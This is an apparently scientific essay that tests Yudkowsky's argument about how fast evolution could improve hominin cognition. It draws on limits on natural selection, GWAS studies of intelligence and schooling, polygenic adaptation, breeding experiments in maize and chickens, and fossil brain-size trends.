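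*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022), a postscript to the original paper, applies this to the brain. If brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation, the 100 million or so generations of animal evolution could have added 10 million bits to their design. The last two million years of human evolution, or about 80,000 generations, could have added only 8,000. Worden concludes that the human brain is mostly a bigger version of other primate brains. If so, Yudkowsky's better "algorithms" would have to fit into about a kilobyte of changes. That is possible, because a small change to a program can make it much more capable. Bits measure how much selection has specified about a design, rather than how well the design works.

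The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome is a list of G letters, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The fitter half of each generation become the parents of the next. In a random population, the number of good letters varies like the number of heads in G coin tosses, with a standard deviation of about half the square root of G. Removing the lower half raises the average by about 0.4 times the square root of G. Sexual reproduction mixes the survivors' genomes and restores much of the variation, so selection can raise the average again. With 100 million letters, evolution could gain thousands of bits per generation, compared with about one without sex.

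In 2007, Yudkowsky relied on Worden's limit to argue that the human genome could hold at most about 25 megabytes of useful information. A computer simulation did not confirm this. Yudkowsky's *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* attributes the error to sexual reproduction. Individuals with the largest number of harmful mutations are the most likely to die, so one death can remove several mutations.

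Worden replies to MacKay that fitness is more like a product than a sum, because one broken enzyme can stop a whole chain of chemical reactions that a cell needs, however good the other enzymes are. For small effects this makes almost no difference, since two 1% advantages give 2.01% when multiplied and 2% when added. The objection matters when the value of one mutation depends heavily on another.

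*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes how large that difference can be. In a standard model that starts from a random genome, if every letter acts independently, the population eventually reaches the best possible genome, after selection has changed about three-quarters of the letters. If every letter affects the value of every other, a population with a genome of five million letters stops improving after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change would make the genome worse.

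Real organisms lie somewhere between these extremes. MacKay's result is therefore a poor guide to how selection builds a new organ, but a reasonable one for traits that many variants influence independently, where selection can improve the trait without fixing any of the variants. Worden's limit applies less firmly to such traits than he claims.

### Mutations that depend on other mutations

Yudkowsky argues that a mutation that depends on an earlier one is unlikely to reach fixation until the earlier one is common. In the example from Read the Sequences, mutation B gives a 5% advantage to people with mutation A and none to anybody else. When 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. When half the population has A, these rise to 2.5% and 5%.

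If each step in a chain of such mutations takes 875 generations, about 230 steps fit into 200,000 generations (five million years). In Yudkowsky's dating, that is the whole period from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. With a 1% advantage at each step, the number of steps falls to about 76, and with 0.1% to about 7.

This estimate could be too high because it leaves out the time it takes for the next mutation to appear, which was 1,700 generations in the example above. It could also be too low because it assumes that each mutation starts to spread only after the previous one has reached everybody. If B can begin to spread once half the population has A, a step takes about 440 generations and the chain can be twice as long.

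The limit of 230 steps also applies to each chain of mutations separately, so ten independent chains could produce 2,300 substitutions if the population could sustain that much selection at once. De Boer and colleagues similarly argue that several smaller mutations for language can spread side by side, whereas the linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky had argued that there was time for only one crucial mutation.

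De Boer and colleagues also simulated how mutations might add up to a doubling of reproductive success. A single mutation was very unlikely to achieve this. A typical run took fairly few steps, and almost every run included at least one with an advantage of between 10% and 40%. They based the sizes of the mutations' effects on a small set of data from viruses, so these percentages may not apply to hominins. But the pattern has a more general cause. Large improvements are rare among new mutations and more common among those that reach fixation, because they are more likely to survive.

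### From fitness to cognition

The limits therefore apply to how many useful mutations could reach fixation and how much reproductive advantage they needed, but they are looser than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. If the typical advantage had fallen from 3% to 0.3% after *Homo erectus*, evolution would have slowed but not stopped. Each mutation would have had a 0.6% chance of fixation, and those that succeeded would have taken 8,750 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. The 1.8 million years since then contain about 72,000 generations, enough for eight such mutations in sequence and many more if they spread at the same time.

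No version of these formulas includes a mutation's effect on cognition. Suppose 100 mutations spread among early hominins and another 100 spread later, all with a 3% advantage. If each early mutation added ten points of cognitive ability and each later one added one, the cognitive return per mutation would have fallen by 90%, but both groups would have had the same chance of fixation and taken the same time to spread. This could happen if hominins came to depend more on cognitive ability, so that each added point increased reproductive success ten times as much as before.

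Extra ability could also have become less useful for survival and reproduction, in which case a mutation would have needed a larger cognitive effect to gain the same 3% advantage. The limits on selection are compatible with either history.

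## How many genetic variants affect cognitive ability, and how small are their effects?

Geneticists can find out how much mutations change cognition by studying variants that some living people carry and others don't. Thousands of these variants influence cognitive ability, and a typical common one shifts it by a fraction of an IQ point. Most of the mutations that separate humans from chimpanzees are not among these variants, because everybody now has them.

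### Why the first discoveries were wrong

Before about 2010, researchers usually chose a gene known to be active in the brain and tested whether people with one variant of it scored higher than people with another. *Most Reported Genetic Associations With General Intelligence Are Probably False Positives* describes an attempt to repeat such findings for 12 variants in three samples of 1,759 to 5,571 people. Only one of 32 tests was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two.

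The original samples were often too small. Suppose a variant raises IQ by 0.3 points per copy and has a frequency of 50% in the population. In a study of 500 people, the estimate of its effect has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so the estimate must reach nearly 2 points to be statistically significant. Most such studies would miss the variant, and any that found it would overstate its effect at least sixfold.

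*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review, reports that a variant of the gene *APOE* is associated with slightly lower cognitive function in old age and accounts for about 1% of the variance at that age, an early finding that has held up. The variant may matter mainly because the gene helps repair neurons, and older brains need more repair.

A *genome-wide association study*, or GWAS, does without the guess about which gene matters. A laboratory chip reads hundreds of thousands of places in each person's DNA where people commonly differ, and researchers infer millions more from their neighbours. At each place a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given variant, and the researchers fit a line:

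trait = baseline + a × number of copies + controls + everything else

Here a is the estimated effect of one copy of the variant. The controls include age, sex and measures of ancestry. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a strong result identifies a region of DNA but not necessarily the variant responsible.

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) amounts to about a million independent tests. At the 5% level, about 50,000 of them would be significant by chance even if no variant had an effect, so researchers accept only results that would have a probability below 5 in 100 million if the variant had no effect. At that threshold, a study needs about 150,000 people to have an even chance of detecting a variant that explains 0.02% of a trait's variance. The first GWAS of intelligence with more than 3,000 participants, published in 2011, found no variants.

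### What the large studies found

Geneticists made faster progress with education, because many medical studies already ask participants how long they spent in school. The first large GWAS of education, in 2013, covered about 125,000 people and found three variants that explained about 0.02% of the differences in schooling between people, according to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*.

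Researchers can also add up a person's variants, weighting each by its estimated effect, to produce a *polygenic score*. The score can include variants that are too weak to pass the strict threshold individually. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the scores from successive studies by a single method, so they can be compared.

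| Year of education GWAS | People | Variants found | Variance in schooling predicted by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 293,723 | 74 | 5.8% |
| 2018 | 1,131,881 | 1,271 | 10.1% |
| 2022 | 3,037,499 | 3,952 | 13.3% |

The last row is the paper's own study, in which one copy of the median variant is associated with 1.4 weeks more schooling. The differences are much larger when the variants are combined into a single score. In one American sample, 7% of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 71% in the highest tenth. But people with the same score still differed so much that the score could not usefully predict how far any one person would go in school.

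Schooling also depends on much besides cognitive ability. *Gene discovery and polygenic prediction*, the 2018 study in the table, reported scores that explained 11–13% of the variance in education but only 7–10% of the variance in cognitive performance. Genetic influences also vary with the stage of education. Kvalvik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond years of schooling*, studied 120,527 Norwegians and found that common variants explained the most variance, about 14%, in whether high school graduates went on to a bachelor's degree, and less at the postgraduate stages.

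Studies of intelligence itself are smaller because each participant has to take a test. In *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals*, Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018) found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence, and their genetic scores predicted about 5% of the variance in intelligence.

The largest study so far is *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, October 2026). It used data from the UK Biobank, a health study in which 38% of the participants of European ancestry had never taken its short reasoning test. The researchers estimated the missing scores from 82 other facts about those people. When they hid some real scores and estimated them the same way, the estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.46. For comparison, two sittings of the test itself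 correlate at only about 0.6.

Adding the estimated scores raised the number of variants from 390 to 550, and adding data from other studies raised it to 620, in a sample of 490,700 people. The estimated scores shared somewhat more of their genetics with household income than actual test scores did, so some of the new variants may affect social circumstances more than reasoning. The resulting polygenic scores still predicted actual test scores in three separate groups, and were more accurate than polygenic scores based on fewer participants.

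### From variance to IQ points

Variance is an awkward unit for thinking about a mutation. If a variant makes up a share p of the copies in a population and each copy shifts the trait by a standard deviations, then

variance explained = 2p(1 − p)a²

If a variant at 50% frequency explains 0.02% of the variance, then 0.0002 = 0.5 × a², so each copy has an effect (a) of 0.02 standard deviations. IQ tests are scaled to have a standard deviation of 15 points, so one copy shifts IQ by about 0.3 points. A variant at 1% frequency would have to shift IQ by about 1.5 points per copy to explain the same variance, because so few people carry it.

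The formula also gives a rough estimate of the number of variants. *SNP heritability* is the share of variance that all common variants would explain together if their effects were known exactly. (A SNP is a place where genomes differ by one letter.) Van den Berg and colleagues estimated it at 16% to 23% for intelligence, depending on the test scores used. A thousand variants that each explained 0.02% would account for 20%, but GWAS find the strongest variants first, so the average variant must explain less. If it explains 0.002%, there are about 10,000 variants, each with an effect of roughly a tenth of an IQ point per copy at 50% frequency.

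These effects mostly seem to add together. Okbay and colleagues looked in data from 2.6 million people for variants whose second copy had a different effect on schooling from the first, and found none. They did not test directly for interactions between variants at different places in the genome, which are harder to detect. If those interactions are also weak, variation in cognitive ability is closer to MacKay's model, in which each letter contributes independently, than to Worden's broken chain of reactions.

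### What comparisons within families remove

Some of the effect that an ordinary GWAS estimates for a variant may not be caused by that variant. A child inherits only half of each parent's DNA, but the other half still influences the home the child grows up in. If parents with certain variants stay in school longer and earn more, those variants will seem to help their children even if the children's own copies do nothing. Population structure causes a similar bias, because a variant may happen to be common in a region with good schools, and controls for ancestry remove only part of this bias.

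*Assortative mating*, in which people have children with partners like themselves, also inflates the estimates. If one variant lengthens schooling by improving memory and another by increasing patience, couples who met at university will tend to pass both to the same children. The estimated effect of each variant then includes part of the other's effect. Okbay and colleagues found that partners' polygenic scores for education correlated at 0.175. If people had matched on schooling alone, the correlation would have been about 0.03, so they must also have matched on other traits correlated with the score, such as ancestry or where they lived.

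Researchers can get around these problems by comparing siblings, or children whose parents have the same scores, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies of each gene a child receives. This isolates the *direct effect* of a person's own DNA. Okbay and colleagues made these comparisons with about 53,000 people who had a sibling in the data and 3,500 who had both parents in it.

| Polygenic score for | Direct effect, as a share of the ordinary estimate | Share of the predicted variance that is direct |
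|---|---|---|
| Education | 56% | 31% |
| Cognitive performance | 82% | 68% |
| Height | 91% | 83% |

The last column is the square of the middle one, because variance depends on the square of an effect. An education score that predicts 13% of the variance in schooling therefore predicts only about 4% through direct effects. The correction for cognitive performance is smaller, and if it applied equally to every variant, an effect of 0.3 IQ points per copy would become about 0.25.

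The size of the correction depends on what researchers are predicting. In *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development*, the ability of a genetic score for cognitive skills to predict school achievement fell by more than a third within families. Family comparisons draw on families where a parent has two different copies of a variant, so the results may not hold for other families if the variant's effect depends on environment or on other genes (*Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects*, 2024).

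Estimates also transfer poorly between populations. Okbay and colleagues built their education score from people of European ancestry, and among Americans of African ancestry it had only 11% to 15% of its usual predictive power. Differences in how variants are inherited together explain part of the loss, and differences in environment probably explain some of the rest. A low or high average score in another population, living or ancient, is therefore weak evidence about that population's abilities.

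### Disagreement about heritability

Twin and sibling studies usually put the heritability of adult intelligence at 0.6 to 0.8, three or four times the SNP heritability. Geneticists disagree about how much of this gap comes from undiscovered variants and how much from twin estimates that are too high. Twin estimates could be too high, for instance, because they assume that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' environments, which may be wrong.

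Poor measurement explains some of the gap. Random error in a test adds to the total variance without adding genetic variance, which lowers heritability. If a test has a reliability of 0.6, a measured SNP heritability of 0.22 corresponds to about 0.37 for the underlying ability. Fuller IQ tests should have less random error. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) used such tests on British children and estimated heritability from their DNA at 0.46 at age 4 and 0.56 at age 16, though it also filled in missing scores.

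Confounding by family background doesn't seem to account for much of the SNP heritability of intelligence. An earlier family-based analysis, cited by van den Berg and colleagues, estimated the heritability due to direct effects at 0.19, close to the ordinary estimates. It is therefore fairly secure that common variants directly explain around a fifth of the variance in short tests, and the dispute is about any contribution beyond that.

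### Rare variants with large effects

Some individual mutations change cognitive ability a great deal, nearly always for the worse. Van den Berg and colleagues also looked for genes in which very rare, damaging variants were associated with differences in test scores. They found 26, and in every one the damaging variants were associated with lower scores, typically by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, or about 4 to 15 IQ points. Fourteen of the genes were already known causes of developmental disorders.

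One of the 26, *ANKRD12*, shows why rare variants contribute little to the variance. Only 154 of about 438,000 people had a variant that cut the gene's protein short. Carriers scored half a standard deviation lower on average, 25 times the effect of the common variant worth 0.3 IQ points. But because only one person in 2,800 is a carrier, these variants explain only about 0.009% of the variance, less than half as much as the common variant does. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in protein-coding DNA together account for roughly 1% of the variance in adult cognitive performance.

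Damaging variants also tend to lower test scores most in the genes from which natural selection removes them fastest. This is consistent with most working parts of the brain being useful. But we can't learn from a search for broken genes how many changes would improve a working gene, and that number is what matters for cognitive returns.

The effect of a variant can also change as a child grows. Malawsky and colleagues followed 6,495 children with IQ scores at ages 4, 8 and 16. The link between IQ and the children's polygenic scores for education strengthened with age, while the link with rare damaging variants weakened. At age 4, rare variants explained 1.4% of the variance in IQ, about four times as much as being born early did. The association between IQ and variants that disable a gene was nearly four times as strong near the bottom of the IQ range as near the top, but this difference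 had disappeared by age 16.

Both trends held when the researchers accounted for the parents' DNA, although only 958 families had the data for rare variants. Some children with damaging variants may start with health problems, such as heart defects or poor hearing, and catch up after treatment. Or the developing brain may compensate for a single faulty gene. The main results come from one group of children, of whom only 1,012 took the test at age 4, so the exact course of the change is uncertain.

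### Changes that everybody shares

A GWAS can't detect the effect of a variant that has reached fixation. Its frequency p is then 1, so the variance it explains, 2p(1 − p)a², is zero however large a is, even if the variant added ten IQ points to everyone alive.

Strongly favoured mutations also pass through the detectable stage quickly. By the fixation-time formula, a mutation with a 1% advantage spreads through a population of 10,000 in about 1,840 generations, or 46,000 years, which is less than 1% of the time since our lineage separated from that of chimpanzees. Most mutations that greatly improved hominin cognition should therefore have either disappeared early or become universal long ago. The variants that remain are a biased sample, with too few of the large improvements that matter most to Yudkowsky's argument. The commenter who took their small effects as a sign of diminishing returns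 had no earlier effects to compare them with, because a GWAS cannot detect mutations that everyone already carries.

Biologists can study fixed changes by putting human DNA into other animals or removing it from human cells. The best-known example is *ARHGAP11B*, a gene chimpanzees lack, which arose about five million years ago when part of an older gene was copied. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues in Dresden activated it in the brains of mouse embryos. It increased the number of dividing cells that go on to produce neurons, and in some embryos the normally smooth neocortex, the brain's outer layer, began to fold.

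The same group later traced this ability to a change in a single DNA letter, which altered how cells read the copied gene. Without that change, the gene did not increase the number of dividing cells. In 2020 Huttner's group and Japanese colleagues put the gene into marmosets (small monkeys), and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded neocortex. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved. Mice with the gene kept a larger neocortex into adulthood and did better on a test of flexible memory.

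A family of genes called *NOTCH2NL* also arose through copying in the human lineage. Two teams reported in 2018 that these genes keep the brain's precursor cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. When one team removed the genes from human stem cells and grew the cells into clumps of brain tissue, the cells matured too early and the clumps were smaller than usual. A few people lack the stretch of chromosome that contains some of these genes, and they often have small heads, while people with an extra copy often have large ones. That stretch also contains other genes, so the difference may not be due to *NOTCH2NL* alone.

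Other changes affect when and where genes are active. *Human accelerated regions* are stretches of DNA that hardly changed during most of vertebrate or mammalian evolution and then changed rapidly in our lineage. There are about 3,000 of them, and most don't code for proteins. The first one described is 118 letters long. Chimpanzees and chickens differ at two of those letters, while humans and chimpanzees differ at 18. In 2015 researchers at Duke University gave mouse embryos either the human or the chimpanzee version of a region that controls a gene for brain growth. The embryos with the human version had a neocortex about 12% larger.

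So single changes can affect brain growth far more than any common variant that GWAS have found. It is much less clear how much they affected cognition, because most of the experiments counted cells or measured tissue, and a gene may act differently in a mouse than it did in an early hominin. Researchers also chose these genes because they looked important. Hominins may have fixed thousands of other changes that each made a tiny difference. GWAS cannot detect fixed changes of any size, and the small ones are much harder to detect in experiments.

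## How does selection change a trait that depends on thousands of variants?

Selection can greatly raise the average of a polygenic trait without fixing any of the variants behind it. If a thousand favourable variants each become slightly more common, people inherit more of them on average, and the small gains add up. Yudkowsky's premise about weak mutations concerns a different process, in which a new mutation spreads from one copy to the whole population.

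### The response in one generation

The *selection gradient* measures how steeply reproductive success rises with a trait. With a gradient of 0.05, people one standard deviation above the average have 5% more children than average people do. The trait's average then changes in each generation by

response = additive genetic variance × selection gradient

Breeders often use an equivalent formula. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill 2010) gives it as heritability times the selection differential. The differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation.

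We can calculate the selection on a single variant in a similar way. If one copy adds 0.02 standard deviations to the trait, its carriers have 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, more children on average. So

selection coefficient = effect of one copy × selection gradient

Suppose 1,000 variants affect a trait, each at a frequency of 50% and each adding 0.02 standard deviations per copy, which is about the size of effect a large GWAS can detect. Each variant explains 0.02% of the trait's variance, so together they explain 20%. With a selection differential of 0.05 standard deviations, the average rises by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 standard deviations per generation. After 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, it would have risen by 2 standard deviations, or 30 points on an IQ scale.

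Meanwhile, the frequency of each variant has barely changed. A selection coefficient of 0.001 raises it by 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 per generation, from 50% to about 55% in 200 generations. The average person used to carry 1,000 favourable copies out of a possible 2,000 and now carries 1,100. Those 100 extra copies, at 0.02 standard deviations each, account for the whole gain.

In the original population, only about one person in 250,000 had as many as 1,100 favourable copies. That is now the average, because sexual reproduction keeps shuffling the variants into new combinations.

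A new mutation with the same selection coefficient would do much worse. In a population of 10,000, it would have a 0.2% chance of reaching fixation, which would take about 18,000 generations.

Drift affects the existing variants too. In a population of 10,000, chance typically shifts each variant's frequency by about five percentage points over 200 generations, as much as selection does. About one favourable variant in six ends up rarer than it started. But chance makes some variants more common and others rarer, so most of its effect on the trait cancels out. The gain in the trait's average is typically within about 0.06 standard deviations of the expected 2.

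### Fisher's infinitesimal model

In 1918 R. A. Fisher showed that separate genes could produce smoothly varying traits such as height if many of them each contributed a little. The *infinitesimal model* assumes infinitely many variants, each with an infinitesimally small effect. Selection can then change the trait's average without noticeably changing the frequency of any variant, so it does not use up the genetic variance. Children's inherited values form a bell curve around the average of their parents' values. *The infinitesimal model with dominance* explains that this curve is as wide for tall parents as for short ones.

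No genome has infinitely many variants, but 1,000 are enough for a close approximation. In the example, selection reduces the genetic variance by only 1% in 200 generations, because 0.55 × 0.45 is almost as large as 0.5 × 0.5. Jain and Stephan (2015), in *Response of Polygenic Traits Under Stabilizing Selection and Mutation*, found that the variance changes little during adaptation when most effects are small. When most effects are large, a few variants can dominate the response and the approximation fails.

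Courau, Lambert and Schertzer (2025), in *The gene's-eye view of quantitative genetics*, derived this behaviour from a model of individual genes. They proved that as the number of genes grows, each one evolves as if it were under its own weak selection, with a strength that depends on the average state of all the others. The proof requires DNA to be reshuffled quickly enough to stop selection from creating associations between particular variants.

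### Robertson's limit

Even when selection leaves the genetic variance alone, drift slowly removes it. A population with effective size Ne loses a fraction 1/(2Ne) of its variance in each generation, and the response shrinks in proportion. In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson added up the shrinking responses and found that

total response = 2Ne × response in the first generation

Half of this comes within about 1.4Ne generations. Barton (2022), in *The “New Synthesis”*, reports that the limit fits experiments remarkably well.

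If the example took place in a herd with an effective size of 100, the total response would be 200 × 0.01, or 2 standard deviations. Drift would eventually fix or eliminate every variant, and each favourable one would have about a 55% chance of fixation instead of 50%. The herd would end up with roughly 550 of the favourable variants and no variation left for selection to act on.

The formula holds only when what happens to each variant depends mostly on drift. According to *Effect of linkage on limits to artificial selection*, this requires the population size times the selection coefficient to be below about 0.5. In a population of 10,000 the product is 10, and selection would fix practically all 1,000 favourable variants and then stop, after a gain of 20 standard deviations. The formula would give an impossible gain of 200.

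New mutations can extend the response beyond these limits. According to Hill, mutation typically adds genetic variance equal to about 0.1% of a trait's non-genetic variance each generation. At that rate, mutation would take 250 generations to supply as much variance as the example started with. Even genetically uniform populations respond to selection after a delay, as *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes, and that response can only come from new mutations.

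### A century of maize and fifty years of chickens

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels. His successors have continued the experiment, analysing individual ears and planting seed from roughly the best fifth. Dudley (2007) describes the results in *From Means to QTL*. The original maize contained about 4.7% oil. By generation 61 the high-oil line had more than any unselected strain of maize, and by generation 100 it had reached 22.4%. The low-oil line stopped responding after generation 76, when almost no oil remained.

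The high-oil line gained 0.22 percentage points per generation in the first nine generations and 0.16 in generations 59 to 100. Returns per generation therefore fell only slightly, but returns per unit of selection fell steeply. At first, the offspring of the chosen ears kept half of their parents' advantage over the average. In generations 59 to 88, they kept only 8%. Gains per generation probably stayed high because the ears varied more by then, so the best fifth were further above the rest.

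When researchers crossed the high and low lines at generation 70, they estimated that about 50 places in the genome contributed to the difference in oil. According to Hill, none accounted for more than about 0.3 of the 17 percentage points between the lines. Dudley estimates that the favourable variants had a frequency of only about 20% in the original maize. This helps to explain the long response, because a rare variant contributes more variance as its frequency rises towards 50%. When the breeders reversed selection in part of the high-oil line after 48 generations, its oil content fell, so the line still carried both variants that raise oil and variants that lower it.

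Many other variants must have reached fixation, however, because the breeding population was tiny. Dudley's figures for inbreeding imply an effective size of no more than about 22. At that size, Robertson's formula limits the total gain to less than 10 percentage points of oil, but the high line gained almost 18. Variants that start rare and face strong selection can raise the total to as much as twice Robertson's figure, and new mutations can add to it. Hill attributes most of the response to variation in the original maize and some to later mutations. Dudley also thinks interactions between genes mattered, since a variant that does nothing in one genetic background may have a large effect in another.

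Chickens bred for meat changed even faster. Hill reports a trial in which birds were fed a typical 2001 diet. At eight weeks, birds from a line preserved since 1957 weighed 0.81 kg, and commercial birds from 2001 weighed 3.95 kg. Comparisons on old and new diets showed that at least 80% of the difference was genetic. The heritability of body weight is still about 25%, so breeders have not run out of genetic variation. They also created other problems, including weak legs, which they later had to select against.

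In some experiments, the response to selection stalls much sooner. In *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster*, fruit flies almost stopped responding after 25 generations. Mice selected for running on wheels or building nests reached a limit after 20 to 25 generations. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* suggests that the mice may have reached this limit because of selection against harmful side effects, rather than a lack of genetic variation.

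Breeders also select far more strongly than the example assumes. Choosing the best fifth as parents gives a selection gradient of about 1.4, which is 28 times the example's 0.05. The experiments are good evidence of how far selection can move a trait using existing variation, but they cannot show how strong natural selection for cognition was in hominins.

### The objection to the fixation premise

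Yudkowsky's inference that the mutations behind the human brain must have had appreciable advantages fails if selection raised cognition through standing variation. Suppose the genetic variance in the example came from 100,000 variants instead of 1,000, each adding 0.002 standard deviations per copy. Each variant would have an advantage of only 0.01%. Its frequency would rise from 50% to 50.5% in 200 generations, but the trait would still rise by 2 standard deviations.

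Existing variants have also got past the stage at which most new mutations disappear. Some may have become common by drift while they had no effect on reproduction, and become useful only after conditions changed. In a population of 10,000, a variant with an advantage of 0.1% has a 0.2% chance of fixation when there is one copy and a 33% chance at a frequency of 1%, and is almost certain to fix at 50%.

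Barton argues that adaptation is most efficient when drift dominates selection on each variant. Selection can act only through a species' limited number of births and deaths, and spreading their effect over many weakly selected variants produces the largest expected number of favourable substitutions.

The objection also weakens Yudkowsky's answer to the problem of intensifying selection, because that answer assumes a minimum return for each mutation, and standing variation has no such minimum.

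Smaller effects still slow the response to selection, because genetic variance depends on the square of a variant's effect. If every variant's effect fell to a tenth, the variance would fall to a hundredth, and so would the response. Selection ten times as strong would bring the response back to only a tenth of its original rate, and restoring it fully would also take ten times as many variants. A steep fall in each variant's cognitive effect would therefore have slowed hominin evolution unless stronger selection or more variants made up for it.

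### What happens over millions of years

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that standing variation runs out. If the gradient in the example stayed at 0.05, a population of 10,000 would lose half of its genetic variance in about 1,800 generations, or 45,000 years. Most of the favourable variants would reach fixation within about 10,000 generations, and the response would then stop unless new mutations arose. Our lineage separated from that of chimpanzees about 260,000 generations ago, so the variants present at the start could have supplied only a small part of its evolution since then.

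The infinitesimal model works well for hundreds of generations, but Barton accepts that it is unlikely to hold on this timescale. Two populations can differ in a trait by many standard deviations without any fixed genetic differences, but species that separated long ago no longer share enough variants for this to explain how much they differ.

Fixation may come long after the trait has changed. *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* (Hayward and Sella, 2022) models a population in which the most favourable value of a trait suddenly shifts. The average moves most of the way to the new value quickly, through small changes in the frequencies of many variants. Selection for a higher value then fades, and the small changes turn into a slight excess of favourable fixations over about 2N generations, where N is the population size, or some 500,000 years for a population of 10,000.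 Variants with large effects contribute a lot to the early change but rarely reach fixation, because selection removes them once the average is near its new best value.

In this model, new mutations contribute substantially to the lasting change only when variants with large effects supply most of the original variance. Hayward and Sella cite evidence that hard sweeps were rare in roughly the last 500,000 years of human evolution. Their results may not apply to traits that depend on few variants, or to a shift so large that it greatly reduces the population's fitness. Their model also doesn't cover traits that selection pushes in one direction for millions of years, as may have happened with hominin cognition.

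Over such a period, evolution needs a continuing supply of useful mutations, and we cannot work out how large that supply was from the mutation rate. At Hill's typical rate, a population of 10,000 would eventually build up 80 times the genetic variance in the example if selection removed none of it. Real populations have far less, partly because many mutations that improve one trait do harm elsewhere in the body.

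So Yudkowsky's premise holds somewhat better over millions of years, although drift still sets no sharp cut-off. It fits best where progress depended on something that no existing variant could provide. The duplicated gene *ARHGAP11B*, for instance, arose in one individual and could have been lost like any other new mutation.

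## How fast did hominin brains grow, compared with what selection allows?

Brains don't fossilise, but the space inside a fossil skull, called the *endocranial volume*, is a good guide to brain size. It roughly quadrupled between the earliest hominins and *Homo sapiens*. Selection on existing variation could have produced this change more than a hundred times faster.

### The fossil series

The earliest hominins, about seven million years ago, had brains of around 350 ml, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. That is slightly smaller than the brains of living great apes. The table shows approximate dates and average brain volumes for later species. The volumes come from *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019).

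| Species | Lived (years ago) | Volume | Skulls | Female body mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–2.9 million | 458 ml | 6 | 30 kg |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 3.3–2.1 million | 464 ml | 8 | 30 kg |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.4 million | 609 ml | 6 | 32 kg |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million–110,000 | 969 ml | 40 | 57 kg |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 | 1,426 ml | 23 | 65 kg |
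| *Homo sapiens* (fossils) | from 300,000 | 1,478 ml | 66 | 57 kg |

Yudkowsky's argument from timing works only if the steps from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* were similar in size. Whether they were depends on how we measure them. Larger animals generally have larger brains, so the last row below compares each species' brain with the one Miller and colleagues would expect in a typical primate of the same body mass.

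| Measure of growth | *A. afarensis* to *H. erectus* | *H. erectus* to *H. sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| Volume added | 511 ml | 509 ml |
| Percentage increase | 112% | 53% |
| Increase beyond what body mass predicts | 39% | 53% |

Yudkowsky allows 3.2 million years for the first step and 1.8 million for the second. On those dates, brains grew by about 26% per million years in both periods, and growth accelerated on the other two measures. But those dates begin about five million years ago, before *A. afarensis* lived. If we start 3.2 million years ago instead, the first step took only 1.4 million years. On that timeline, percentage growth slowed from about 71% per million years to 26%, and growth relative to body mass was steady. The average for *Homo erectus* also combines skulls from well over a million years, so comparisons between species can't determine the shape of the growth curve.

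### Steady, accelerating or stepped growth

Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, grouped individual skulls from between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago into intervals of 200,000 years. They compared six models of how brain size changed, including random drift, long stability and a steady trend, and the steady trend fitted best by far. Because they used logarithms, a steady trend means a constant percentage increase, which curves upwards on a graph in millilitres. Their data stop before most of the period in which other researchers find rapid growth.

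After adjusting for body mass, Miller and colleagues found that hominin brain size increased faster in later species. They calculated that the brain of *Homo sapiens* is 238% larger than expected for a primate of our size. An accelerating trend fitted the data clearly better than a steady one, but the comparison used only one average for each of nine species.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 skulls to separate brain growth within species from differences between species. Brains grew relative to body mass within species, and this growth was faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. The result held when the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different family trees and plausible alternatives for ages, body masses and disputed species labels.

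However, 184 of those skulls had no matching estimate of body mass, so the researchers chose one at random from the range for the species. A random body mass can't show whether an individual with a larger brain also had a larger body, so some of the brain growth within species could be due to larger bodies. Another method of filling the gaps gave similar results, but it also relied on estimates of the missing body masses.

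Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 233 skulls from 14 earlier studies and found two periods of growth separated by a long pause:

| Years ago | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million | Little change |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | Growth |
| 1.5 to 0.7 million | Little change |
| 0.7 million to 10,000 | Growth |

This pattern appears when the skulls are in groups spanning 100,000 years, which is about the typical error in their dates. The periods of growth look like random change when the groups span 50,000 years, and the pauses look like random change when they span 200,000. The boundaries between the periods are also blurred by several hundred thousand years.

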